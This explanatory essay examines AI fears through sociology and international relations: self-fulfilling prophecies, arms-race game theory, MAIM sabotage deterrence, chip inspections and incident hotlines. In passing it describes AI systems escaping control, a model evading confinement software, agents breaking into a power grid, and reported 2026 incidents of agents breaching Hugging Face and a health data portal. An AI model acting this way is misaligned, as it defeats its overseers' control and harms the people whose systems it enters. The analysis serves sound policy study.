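# Are fears about AI justified? Views from sociology and international relations

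## The fears in question and how the two disciplines study them

Fears about artificial intelligence (AI) range from the loss of office jobs to the extinction of humanity. Much of the argument over them is about what the machines can do now and what they may be able to do in ten years. Sociologists study how people behave in groups, organisations and societies, and international relations scholars study how states deal with one another in war, trade and diplomacy. Both groups ask what governments, companies and the public will do with AI, and what they will do out of fear of it. Scholars in both disciplines disagree about whether the fears are justified. Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

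### Five different fears

People who say they are afraid of AI may fear different things. One fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. In its extreme form, this is a fear of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Another fear is war or an arms race, which could happen even if AI works exactly as ordered, because two governments may still arm against each other, rush poorly tested systems into service and end up fighting. A third is misuse, in which criminals, terrorists or hostile states use a working system to do harm, for instance by breaking into a network, designing a pathogen or faking a politician's voice. Some people fear concentration of power, in which the company or government that owns the best systems no longer has to bargain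 with anybody else. Others fear that AI will take over tasks people now do for pay, and that inequality will widen if the income goes to the owners of the machines.

These fears rest on assumptions that partly exclude one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert statements into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field) to gain military and economic supremacy. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely share that forecast of fast progress, but they expect the builders to lose control of the superintelligence. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work people do now without overturning the economic and military order, so they worry about unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass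 manipulation. The paper has no separate doctrine for misuse, and covers bioweapons and cyberattacks mainly as means by which a leading state might dominate, and impersonation as one of the harms of replacement.

A government can use superintelligence to subdue its rivals only if the superintelligence obeys, so a good argument that AI will escape control is also an argument against a lasting AI-armed empire. Anyone who predicts mass unemployment in an otherwise recognisable economy is assuming that AI neither escapes control nor creates such an empire. Amadori and colleagues concede that the camps overlap and that many experts hedge between them, which seems sensible given how little anyone knows. The differences still matter for policy, because fear of coming second is a reason to speed up AI development while fear of losing control is a reason to slow it down.

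### What "justified" can mean

A fear may be justified in three senses. The evidence may support the belief behind it, meaning that the feared event is about as likely as the person thinks. The stakes may warrant precaution even at low probability, which is why people insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down. Or acting on the fear may do more good than harm.

A catastrophe that is unlikely in any one year can still be likely enough over decades to justify precaution. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of some AI catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year, the same each year and independent of what happened before. Anyone who says "it won't happen this year" is then right 199 times out of 200, and the evidence doesn't support firmly expecting it this year. But the chance of getting through 25 years unharmed is 0.995 to the 25th power, or about 88 percent. That leaves about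 a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe during those years, a risk hardly anyone would accept from a bridge. Twenty-five years without a catastrophe also wouldn't prove that the danger was absent, because that is the likely outcome even at this level of risk.

Nobody knows the real yearly figure, which is a weakness in the argument from precaution, because any probability above zero seems to be enough if the stakes are large enough. The argument can also support opposite policies, since a government can describe losing an AI race and losing control over AI as equally ruinous. Precaution is then a reason both to hurry and to wait. Choosing between them requires knowing what each response would bring about, which is the third sense of the word and a question sociologists have long thought about.

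### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Fears sometimes change the thing feared. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account of how this happens. He began with the Thomas theorem, which W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas had formulated twenty years earlier: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." People respond to what they take a situation to be, and their response has real effects whether or not they were right.

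A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that becomes true because people act on it. In Merton's stricter definition, the belief must be false at the start. His example is a fictitious bank in 1932, the Last National Bank, which is flourishing and can pay out a large part of its resources quickly. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. No bank can repay all its depositors at once, so each withdrawal brings the bank closer to insolvency and gives the people still in the queue more reason to want their money. Within two days the bank is ruined. Merton also noted that the collapse can mislead people who try to learn from it, because the prophet will cite it as proof that he was right from the beginning.

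Merton also used war as an example. When two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event never happens. Both effects make it hard to judge AI warnings by whether they come true. If a warning leads companies to take precautions and no disaster follows, the warning may have been unfounded or it may have worked.

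Merton's parable of the bank run is more persuasive than the historical evidence for it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed statistical studies of American bank runs and found clear evidence that runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but scant evidence that they often caused solvent banks to fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his story, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors in their fundamentals. Biggs therefore calls a prophecy self-fulfilling only if the belief causes behaviour, the behaviour causes the outcome, and at least some of the people involved mistake the order of events and think their belief merely reflected the facts. The test is whether things would have turned out differently had they believed something else. Anyone who claims that fear of an AI race creates the race needs to apply this test,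 because rivals sometimes arm for other reasons.

Biggs also explains why sensible people join a bank run. A depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank wastes only a trip, but one who leaves it in a failing bank loses everything, and waiting for better information raises the risk. Withdrawing at once is therefore rational even if the rumour is probably false. The fear is justified as a precaution for each depositor, but it may not be justified by the evidence, and it does harm if enough depositors act on it.

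AI falls somewhere between Merton's examples of a bank, which can fail because people believe it will, and Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions. People's beliefs about a program do not change whether it can break into a particular server, but they strongly influence whether anyone pays to build such a program, or connects it to a weapon because a rival might do so first.

### Three schools of international relations

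International relations scholars became interested in AI in the early 2000s, mainly through autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can find and attack targets without further human action. Bode (2024), in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, reviewed the literature that followed and found four established themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. According to Bode, scholars have more recently questioned whether an arms race is inevitable and looked beyond the great powers to technology companies and the Global South. Many of the concepts still come from three older schools of thought.

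Realists explain states' behaviour as the pursuit of security and power in a world with no authority above them. A government that misjudges its neighbour cannot count on rescue, so it must judge the neighbour by its capabilities more than by its promises. Realists therefore pay attention to relative gains, since an agreement that makes both sides richer can still be a bad one if the rival gains more. They also stress the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe. Arsenault (2023), in her *Review* of a book by Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala on AI and international relations theories, thought that the competition for AI seemed to confirm the realist view of what states want. She was less sure about the realist view of who acts. Realists treat states as nearly the only actors that count, and it is unclear how that view accounts for weapons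 that make their own decisions or the companies that build the leading systems.

Liberal institutionalists accept that rivals distrust one another but argue that rules, monitoring and repeated dealings can still let them cooperate. A state that cheats may lose future agreements, and inspections or shared reporting make cheating easier to spot. Two governments may both prefer fewer accidents even if one benefits somewhat more. Burton (2024), in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, finds that much of this approach applies to AI, including a system of international rules, greater openness about the technology, and forums for consultation and mediation. But Bode observed in 2024 that international initiatives had so far produced little beyond non-binding and often vague statements and guidelines. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, for example,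 recommends that AI systems pose no unreasonable safety risk but does not specify which risks are reasonable.

Constructivists hold that threats, interests and identities depend on shared ideas as well as material facts. The same AI system alarms a government when a rival owns it and reassures that government when an ally does. Such enmity develops over time and is not inevitable, so constructivists study how states come to see themselves and others, and how norms (shared understandings of what is appropriate) take hold. Norms can form without a treaty, and some of the research that Bode reviews traces them to how people design and use AI for weapons. Other critical scholars study securitization, the presentation of an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. Burton argues that talk of AI as an existential threat serves political and commercial purposes,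 including funding military AI projects, which could be true even if the threat is real.

### What sociologists look at

Sociologists first treated AI as a question about their own discipline. Woolgar (1985), in *Why not a Sociology of Machines?*, suggested using it to reconsider sociology's central axiom, that there is something distinctively social about human behaviour. According to The Washington Spectator, Alan Wolfe argued in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1991 that machines lack the human capacity to interpret and act in ambiguous situations. The debate continues in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, where Lindgren and Holmström want researchers to treat technological and human actors as social actors on equal terms.

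Most sociological work that bears on the fears is more concrete. Sociologists of organisations study how companies, laboratories and armies make decisions in practice, which may differ a good deal from the official procedure. They look at what happens to an engineer's warning as it passes up to the people who set the release date, and at whether some systems are so intricate and fast that accidents are to be expected (Charles Perrow's "normal accidents"). Sociologists who study inequality ask who gains from a technology and who loses, which average figures for growth or employment can hide.

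Sociologists study how people use expectations about the future, which they can do without knowing whether those expectations will come true. For example, a founder can use a forecast that AI will transform the economy within five years to raise money, and a minister can use it to defend a budget. Sociologists take a similar approach to how social problems are defined. Many harmful conditions never become public issues, and others become issues very quickly, so researchers ask who claimed a condition was a problem, which journalists and officials took up the claim, and what dropped off the agenda in the meantime. This approach can explain why one danger gets more attention than another, but it cannot by itself show that the attention is misplaced.

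Sociologists' current arguments about AI extend beyond attention. *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* (Marres, 2026) introduces a debate in which some contributors hope AI will help social scientists model how knowledge and action influence each other. Nick Gane and Roger Burrows, also in the debate, see AI mainly as a matter of political economy. Marres takes from the critics the worry that relying on AI could erode a society's ability to govern itself and learn from its mistakes.

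### What they must take from computer science

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can sometimes evade the software meant to confine it. Computer scientists can say how often this happens and under what conditions. Sociologists can say something about whether the company will delay the launch, given its investors, competitors and habits. International relations scholars can study whether a rival government would believe an announced delay, or use it to catch up. In general, sociology and international relations have grounds to judge incentives, institutions and people's reactions, but they have no method of their own for finding out what the systems can do.

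Burton tells his colleagues to spend as much time on computer science journals as on international relations ones. His example is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from. He notes that computer scientists have written extensively about the techniques, but almost nobody has written about the political causes and consequences. But the *Disruptive Technologies Workshop Report* from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, warns that technical detail and persistent hype together make AI's impact hard for non-specialists to understand.

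Borrowed judgements about capability also go out of date. In the 2023 book that Arsenault reviewed, Ndzendze and Marwala reasoned that the systems then in use were "narrow", each able to learn a specific task, and so gave no cause to fear that superintelligent AI would soon replace traditional actors. Amadori and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the length of task that AI could complete on its own rose from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR described its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks. Although this doesn't establish that superintelligence is near, frontier AI systems are no longer each limited to one specific task. A sociologist or a realist who wants to dismiss the larger fears in 2026 therefore needs a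 different premise.

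## The realist case: rivalry gives states reason to fear

Realists worry more about the owners of AI than about the machines. They combine general claims about states with some facts about AI to conclude that two governments that only want to be safe can still push each other into a dangerous race. Strategists outside the realist school use this reasoning too, and those who use it disagree about how large the danger is and what to do about it.

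### How two cautious states end up racing

Realists argue that because no authority stands above states, each must plan for what its rival could do. Even if the rival's leader is friendly, a hostile successor may inherit the same weapons.

Suspicion alone doesn't produce an arms race. Two suspicious neighbours can live side by side if each protects itself with things that are no use for an invasion, such as bunkers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on arms races and notes that a country's efforts to protect itself are especially likely to threaten others when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. Much of AI is hard to tell apart in this way. For example, a program that finds holes in a country's own networks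 so that engineers can close them can also find holes in someone else's.

AI also has both civil and military uses and is hard to inspect. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that algorithms that run supply chains can also coordinate swarms of drones. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civil and military uses look nearly the same, so a government can easily hide military work behind commercial work. An inspection thorough enough to catch this would expose trade secrets and military weaknesses, which gives even a state with nothing to hide good reason to refuse. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks governments could track most of the computing power behind frontier AI, which matters a good deal to liberal institutionalists.

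If Brundage is wrong, neither government can tell whether the other is expanding its AI programme as a precaution or as a threat, which creates a security dilemma.

### What the winner might gain, and why the loser might strike

States have much more to fear from a rival's AI if coming first brings a lasting advantage. Most of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most important mental tasks at least as well as people can. According to Amadori and colleagues, adherents of the dominance doctrine expect that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's and the gap will keep widening by itself. On this view, a lead of a few months could then become permanent. The leader would use its AI to develop missile defences, cyberweapons that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and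 automated factories that produce arms in huge numbers. Amadori and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether a state that won such a race could remain internally stable.

International relations scholars have long worried about large shifts in the balance of power, because a state that expects to be much weaker in five years may prefer to fight now. The rising state could promise not to abuse its future strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise later. A war fought for this reason is called preventive, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems about to begin. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

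Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the path to war most closely tied to the AGI race. The attacker might bomb data centres or chip factories, corrupt the models, cut the power supply or assassinate researchers. He compares Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss to Japan's in 1941, when strategic desperation led to a disastrous war. But he also gives reasons why Chinese leaders might not attack. They could let the Americans pay for the breakthrough, then steal the results and try to use them better. They might doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Deterrence also usually works, since hostility between states is common but war is rare.

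Mueller thinks that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress, which recalls Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. He therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI can do in war. He admits that the American government has little influence on these beliefs compared with companies that want to attract investors.

### The choice as a game

A simple game shows what these arguments depend on. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the other state's payoffs follow the same pattern.

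| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Suppose two rival states each score 4 if both restrain their AI development and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each state does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do, so both race and score 2, although both could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better relations wouldn't solve it, because even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint gains by racing.

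Now suppose racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because an AI that a state builds in a hurry is likely to harm its owner too. A state that is sure its rival will restrain should also restrain, because mutual restraint is worth 4. If it is sure the rival will race, it should race as well. If it is unsure, the choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is more than two-thirds. At 70 percent, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. At 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. Two governments that would both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing because each puts the probability of the other's restraint below two-thirds.

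Abraham and colleagues derive the payoffs in a similar game from what is at stake. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates by neglecting safety, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one-half, of reaching AGI first. Before subtracting *c*, the expected gain from accelerating alone is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and mutual restraint is better for both countries.

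For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one-quarter, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries race. If it is 3, restraint can hold, and the payoffs imply that a country should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is at least 2/3 likely to do the same. That threshold is the gain divided by the cost, so restraint requires more trust when the prize is bigger and less when the shared danger is bigger.

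Abraham and colleagues simplify their model by assuming that exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI, that governments direct their companies, and that both sides have the same view of the risks and benefits. The last assumption is the least realistic. A government that dismisses the risk of losing control of AI will race against one that takes it seriously, and the worried government may then decide that it has to race too. The model also does not estimate how much a country would gain from AGI or how dangerous it would be, and strategists disagree most about both.

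### How much is coming first worth?

James Fearon, in the same volume as Mueller, argues that nuclear weapons make dominance worth much less than adherents of the dominance doctrine think. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's thousands of extra warheads don't change that. According to Fearon, nuclear weapons turned great-power conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, into an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state may outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

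AGI could undo this only by making possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. The plan would have thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If a thousand independent steps each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the whole sequence would work only about 37 percent of the time. Planners would build in backups, but the defender can add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, since a state could smuggle a bomb into the enemy's country by the routes that drug traffickers use.

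Fearon's opponents can always reply that a superintelligence would find a way. He answers that if people may credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow, they can imagine unlimited threats and have no sensible way to choose a policy. It seems better to ask what AGI would struggle to do. However, his argument depends on defenders noticing the threat and adapting in time. He accepts that new AI capabilities could set off a costly and dangerous nuclear arms race as states try to restore their deterrents, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberattack could greatly help conventional forces, at least for a while.

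The protection Fearon describes applies to states with well-prepared nuclear forces, and most states have no nuclear weapons. Even for the United States and China, it doesn't remove every danger. Fearon expects AGI to help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security. His argument therefore mainly counters the fear of being conquered by whoever develops AGI first. If he is right, the reward for racing alone is closer to 3 than to 5, and what each government believes the other will do matters a great deal.

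### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists accept that the prize is enormous and want to stop anyone from winning it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that states will threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangers their survival, and that governments can turn these threats into a fairly stable system of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In terms of the game, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make racing alone a worse choice than restraint.

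Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could probably dominate all others and might even defeat nuclear deterrence. No promise of peaceful use would reassure its rivals. The most plausible way to get so far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. A recursion might also end in loss of control, so even a state's allies would have reason to fear one. Rivals would therefore want to interfere, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because advanced AI development needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Interference could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying equipment.

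The proposal mainly assumes that states can detect a dangerous project before it succeeds and that their threats to stop it are credible. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that governments discuss which activities would provoke them, agree on graduated steps of sabotage, allow some verification, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals take it as a drastic escalation.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the mechanisms differ. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disrupting a project before it is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),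 mentions an earlier proposal that also relied on force, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He meant the threat to enforce an agreement, whereas the minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty.

### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI may advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Developers might spread training over many sites or hide it, and even an open project may leave outsiders unsure how dangerous the system is. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

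Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AIs doing research without people is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too short a time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections run from months to years. But nobody has yet seen a full recursion, and a government that cannot rule out the shorter estimate has reason to strike early. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned about this kind of early strike on poor information.

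The threat may not be credible either. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Sabotage might also fail, since companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that diplomatic norms will change once officials understand this. They add that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. Anonymity might protect the saboteur from retaliation, but the victim would also find it harder to know whose demands to meet.

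Rehman and colleagues raise what seems to be the most serious problem with MAIM. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so if the two losses are about equal, it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state facing sabotage would race regardless of the consequences. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a rival, but a weaker one for calling it deterrence, because deterrence requires that trying leave a state worse off than restraint would.

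They also say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. This is partly fair, since spies and military hackers will be interested in a rival's data centres whatever anyone publishes. But a government that adopts MAIM also has to leave its own projects open to attack. Mueller points out that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. The US government would also have to persuade private companies to agree.

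### Fear of losing and fear of the race

People who accept the realist picture of world politics can still give opposite advice. Those who mainly fear falling behind want their own side to hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wants the United States to gain a decisive lead first and then offer China a deal that includes safety norms and a share of the peaceful benefits. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States conceals and hardens its AI projects and threatens massive retaliation for sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

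Others mainly fear the race itself. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage thinks that unrestrained competition drives companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that present policies will likely lead to an international crisis or worse. Sarah Kreps, however, thinks a faster race could be safer if it were also more open, because the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know little about each other's progress and can easily miscalculate. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make that openness less likely. It probably would if governments believe the dominance doctrine's claim about the value of a small lead, because a laboratory that publishes its progress helps its competitors as well as calming them.

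In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster however the technology develops. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it. Mueller's earlier chapter supports part of this approach, since many resilience measures pose little threat to anyone else. However, such measures interfere with MAIM, because spare data centres and better security make sabotage harder.

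## The liberal institutionalist case: agreements can reduce the danger

Liberal institutionalists accept the realists' account of how two cautious states can end up racing, but deny that a race is inevitable. In *After Hegemony* (1984), a classic version of this argument, Robert Keohane says that governments set up international institutions out of self-interest, because institutions help them learn what other governments are doing, bargain more easily and find out which partners keep their word.

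Rivals also share some interests, most clearly in avoiding accidents. Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese power grid. Neither government would want Beijing to mistake this accident for an attack. A promise to report such accidents gives neither side much of an advantage, so even a government that worries about relative gains can make it. An agreement to limit what AI systems can do is much harder, because each side has to give up a possible advantage and believe that the other has done the same.

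### When cheating doesn't pay

In the realists' prisoner's dilemma, a state that races alone scores 5, while each state scores 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Both race if they play only once, but if they play repeatedly with no known end, a state tempted to cheat also has to consider how its rival will respond in later rounds.

How much this matters depends on *d*, the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. If *d* is 0.8, then 10 points in the next round are worth 8 now, and 10 points in the round after that are worth 6.4. The weight is low when leaders are impatient or think the game may soon be over.

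Suppose both states restrain themselves, but each will race permanently once it discovers the other cheating. If discovery takes *L* rounds, the cheat scores 5 in each of those rounds and 2 in every later one. The later rounds carry a share *d*ᴸ of the total weight, so cheating is worth an average of 5(1 − *d*ᴸ) + 2*d*ᴸ per round, or 5 − 3*d*ᴸ. Restraint is worth 4, so it holds when *d*ᴸ is at least one-third. With *d* at 0.8, *d*ᴸ is about 0.41 after four rounds but falls just below one-third, to 0.328, after five, so inspectors must find the cheating within four rounds.

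The table gives the longest delay at which restraint still holds, first for the original game and then for one in which racing alone is worth 8. In the second game, *d*ᴸ has to be at least two-thirds for restraint to hold.

| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Racing alone is worth 5 | Racing alone is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round | restraint fails |
| 0.8 | 4 rounds | 1 round |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 3 rounds |
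| 0.95 | 21 rounds | 7 rounds |

How good the inspections must be therefore depends on how much a state gains by coming first. If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons keep that gain small, fairly slow inspections may be enough. If the dominance doctrine is right, a state that cheated could win outright before anyone noticed, and there would be no later rounds to punish it in. Repetition would then help only if inspectors discovered the cheating before the project succeeded. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the liberal argument, and better diplomacy alone can't fix it.

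Inspections don't have to be very reliable, however. Suppose inspectors have a fixed chance of catching a cheat in each round. With *d* at 0.8 and racing alone worth 5, a one-in-eight chance is enough to deter cheating. Such inspectors take eight rounds on average to catch a cheat, twice the earlier limit, but they sometimes succeed in the first or second round, so the cheat can't count on a safe period.

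The simple game understates the problem of false alarms. If each round carries a 5 percent chance that one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, an agreement with permanent punishment has only about a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 rounds. Governments therefore need reversible penalties and a way to explain suspicious events. But these milder penalties deter less, so inspectors have to catch cheating sooner. A cautious government may also refuse to join even when cheating wouldn't benefit the cheater overall, because it scores 0 in every round when its rival cheats undetected.

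### Inspecting chips and data centres

Most inspection proposals start with the hardware, because satellites can't detect an algorithm. Frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Miles Brundage thinks governments could track most of this computing power. If he is right, a large secret project would be hard to equip.

Inspectors need to know how chips are used as well as how many there are, because the same data centre can train a dangerous model or recommend films. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how they might find out. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights it was holding, which are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. The developer would keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and check the saved weights against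 the record, if necessary by repeating part of the training. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could assemble an unregistered data centre.

A developer could evade this scheme by using chips that aren't on the register, and better algorithms might let a smaller, less conspicuous data centre do the same work. Inspectors would also come close to trade and military secrets, a risk that worries Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. The repeated game shows that an inspection system can miss many small violations and still work, provided that they don't give any state a decisive lead. Nobody yet knows how much computing power such a lead would require.

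### An agency on the nuclear model

The most familiar design is an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues suggested something like it in 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works cover the early development of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

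Under proposals of this kind, inspectors would monitor advanced chips as the scarce ingredient, much as they monitor enriched uranium. Critics answer that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose, meaning that people use and improve it across most of an economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies build much of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA's rules. Hatz accepts the differences but argues that the comparison is useful because it gives scholars precise terms for strategic problems, shows them what is unlikely to work, and makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss.

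She included only works that draw on the nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, and such works were always likely to present the case as instructive. Her review therefore can't show whether aviation or finance would be a better model.

The failures in the nuclear record are probably more useful than the successes. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was more successful, but only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt a broad AI agreement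 is likely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would mean.

Their lesson is that a rival won't think a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's lead, which is awkward for American policy. Cui Fan, a Beijing trade professor quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Beijing may accept those terms for accident reports, which don't restrict its own programme. But a cap on capabilities that froze the American lead would look much more like the Baruch Plan.

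Technical cooperation on safety is a less ambitious option, and Hatz describes two relevant findings. Ding studied American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with Moscow and Beijing, and found that more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because each risked exposing sensitive information. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The model shows only that this could happen, but that is still a reason to pair shared safety methods with some limit on how fast the partners deploy.

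### Hotlines for AI incidents

A hotline requires much less trust than an inspection because neither side has to open its data centres. The two governments can use it to deal with false alarms and accidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before they need to.

The procedures behind a hotline matter more than the phone line itself. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can only share what it knows about. The two governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the messages. An AI agent entering websites or networks in the other country without permission would be a likely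 reason to notify. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times quotes Christopher LaRoche, who points out that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking deliberately. A hotline alone wouldn't solve this, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the line to call it an accident. A government would be easier to believe if it had already reported smaller incidents honestly, which is a modest version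 of the liberal argument about reputation.

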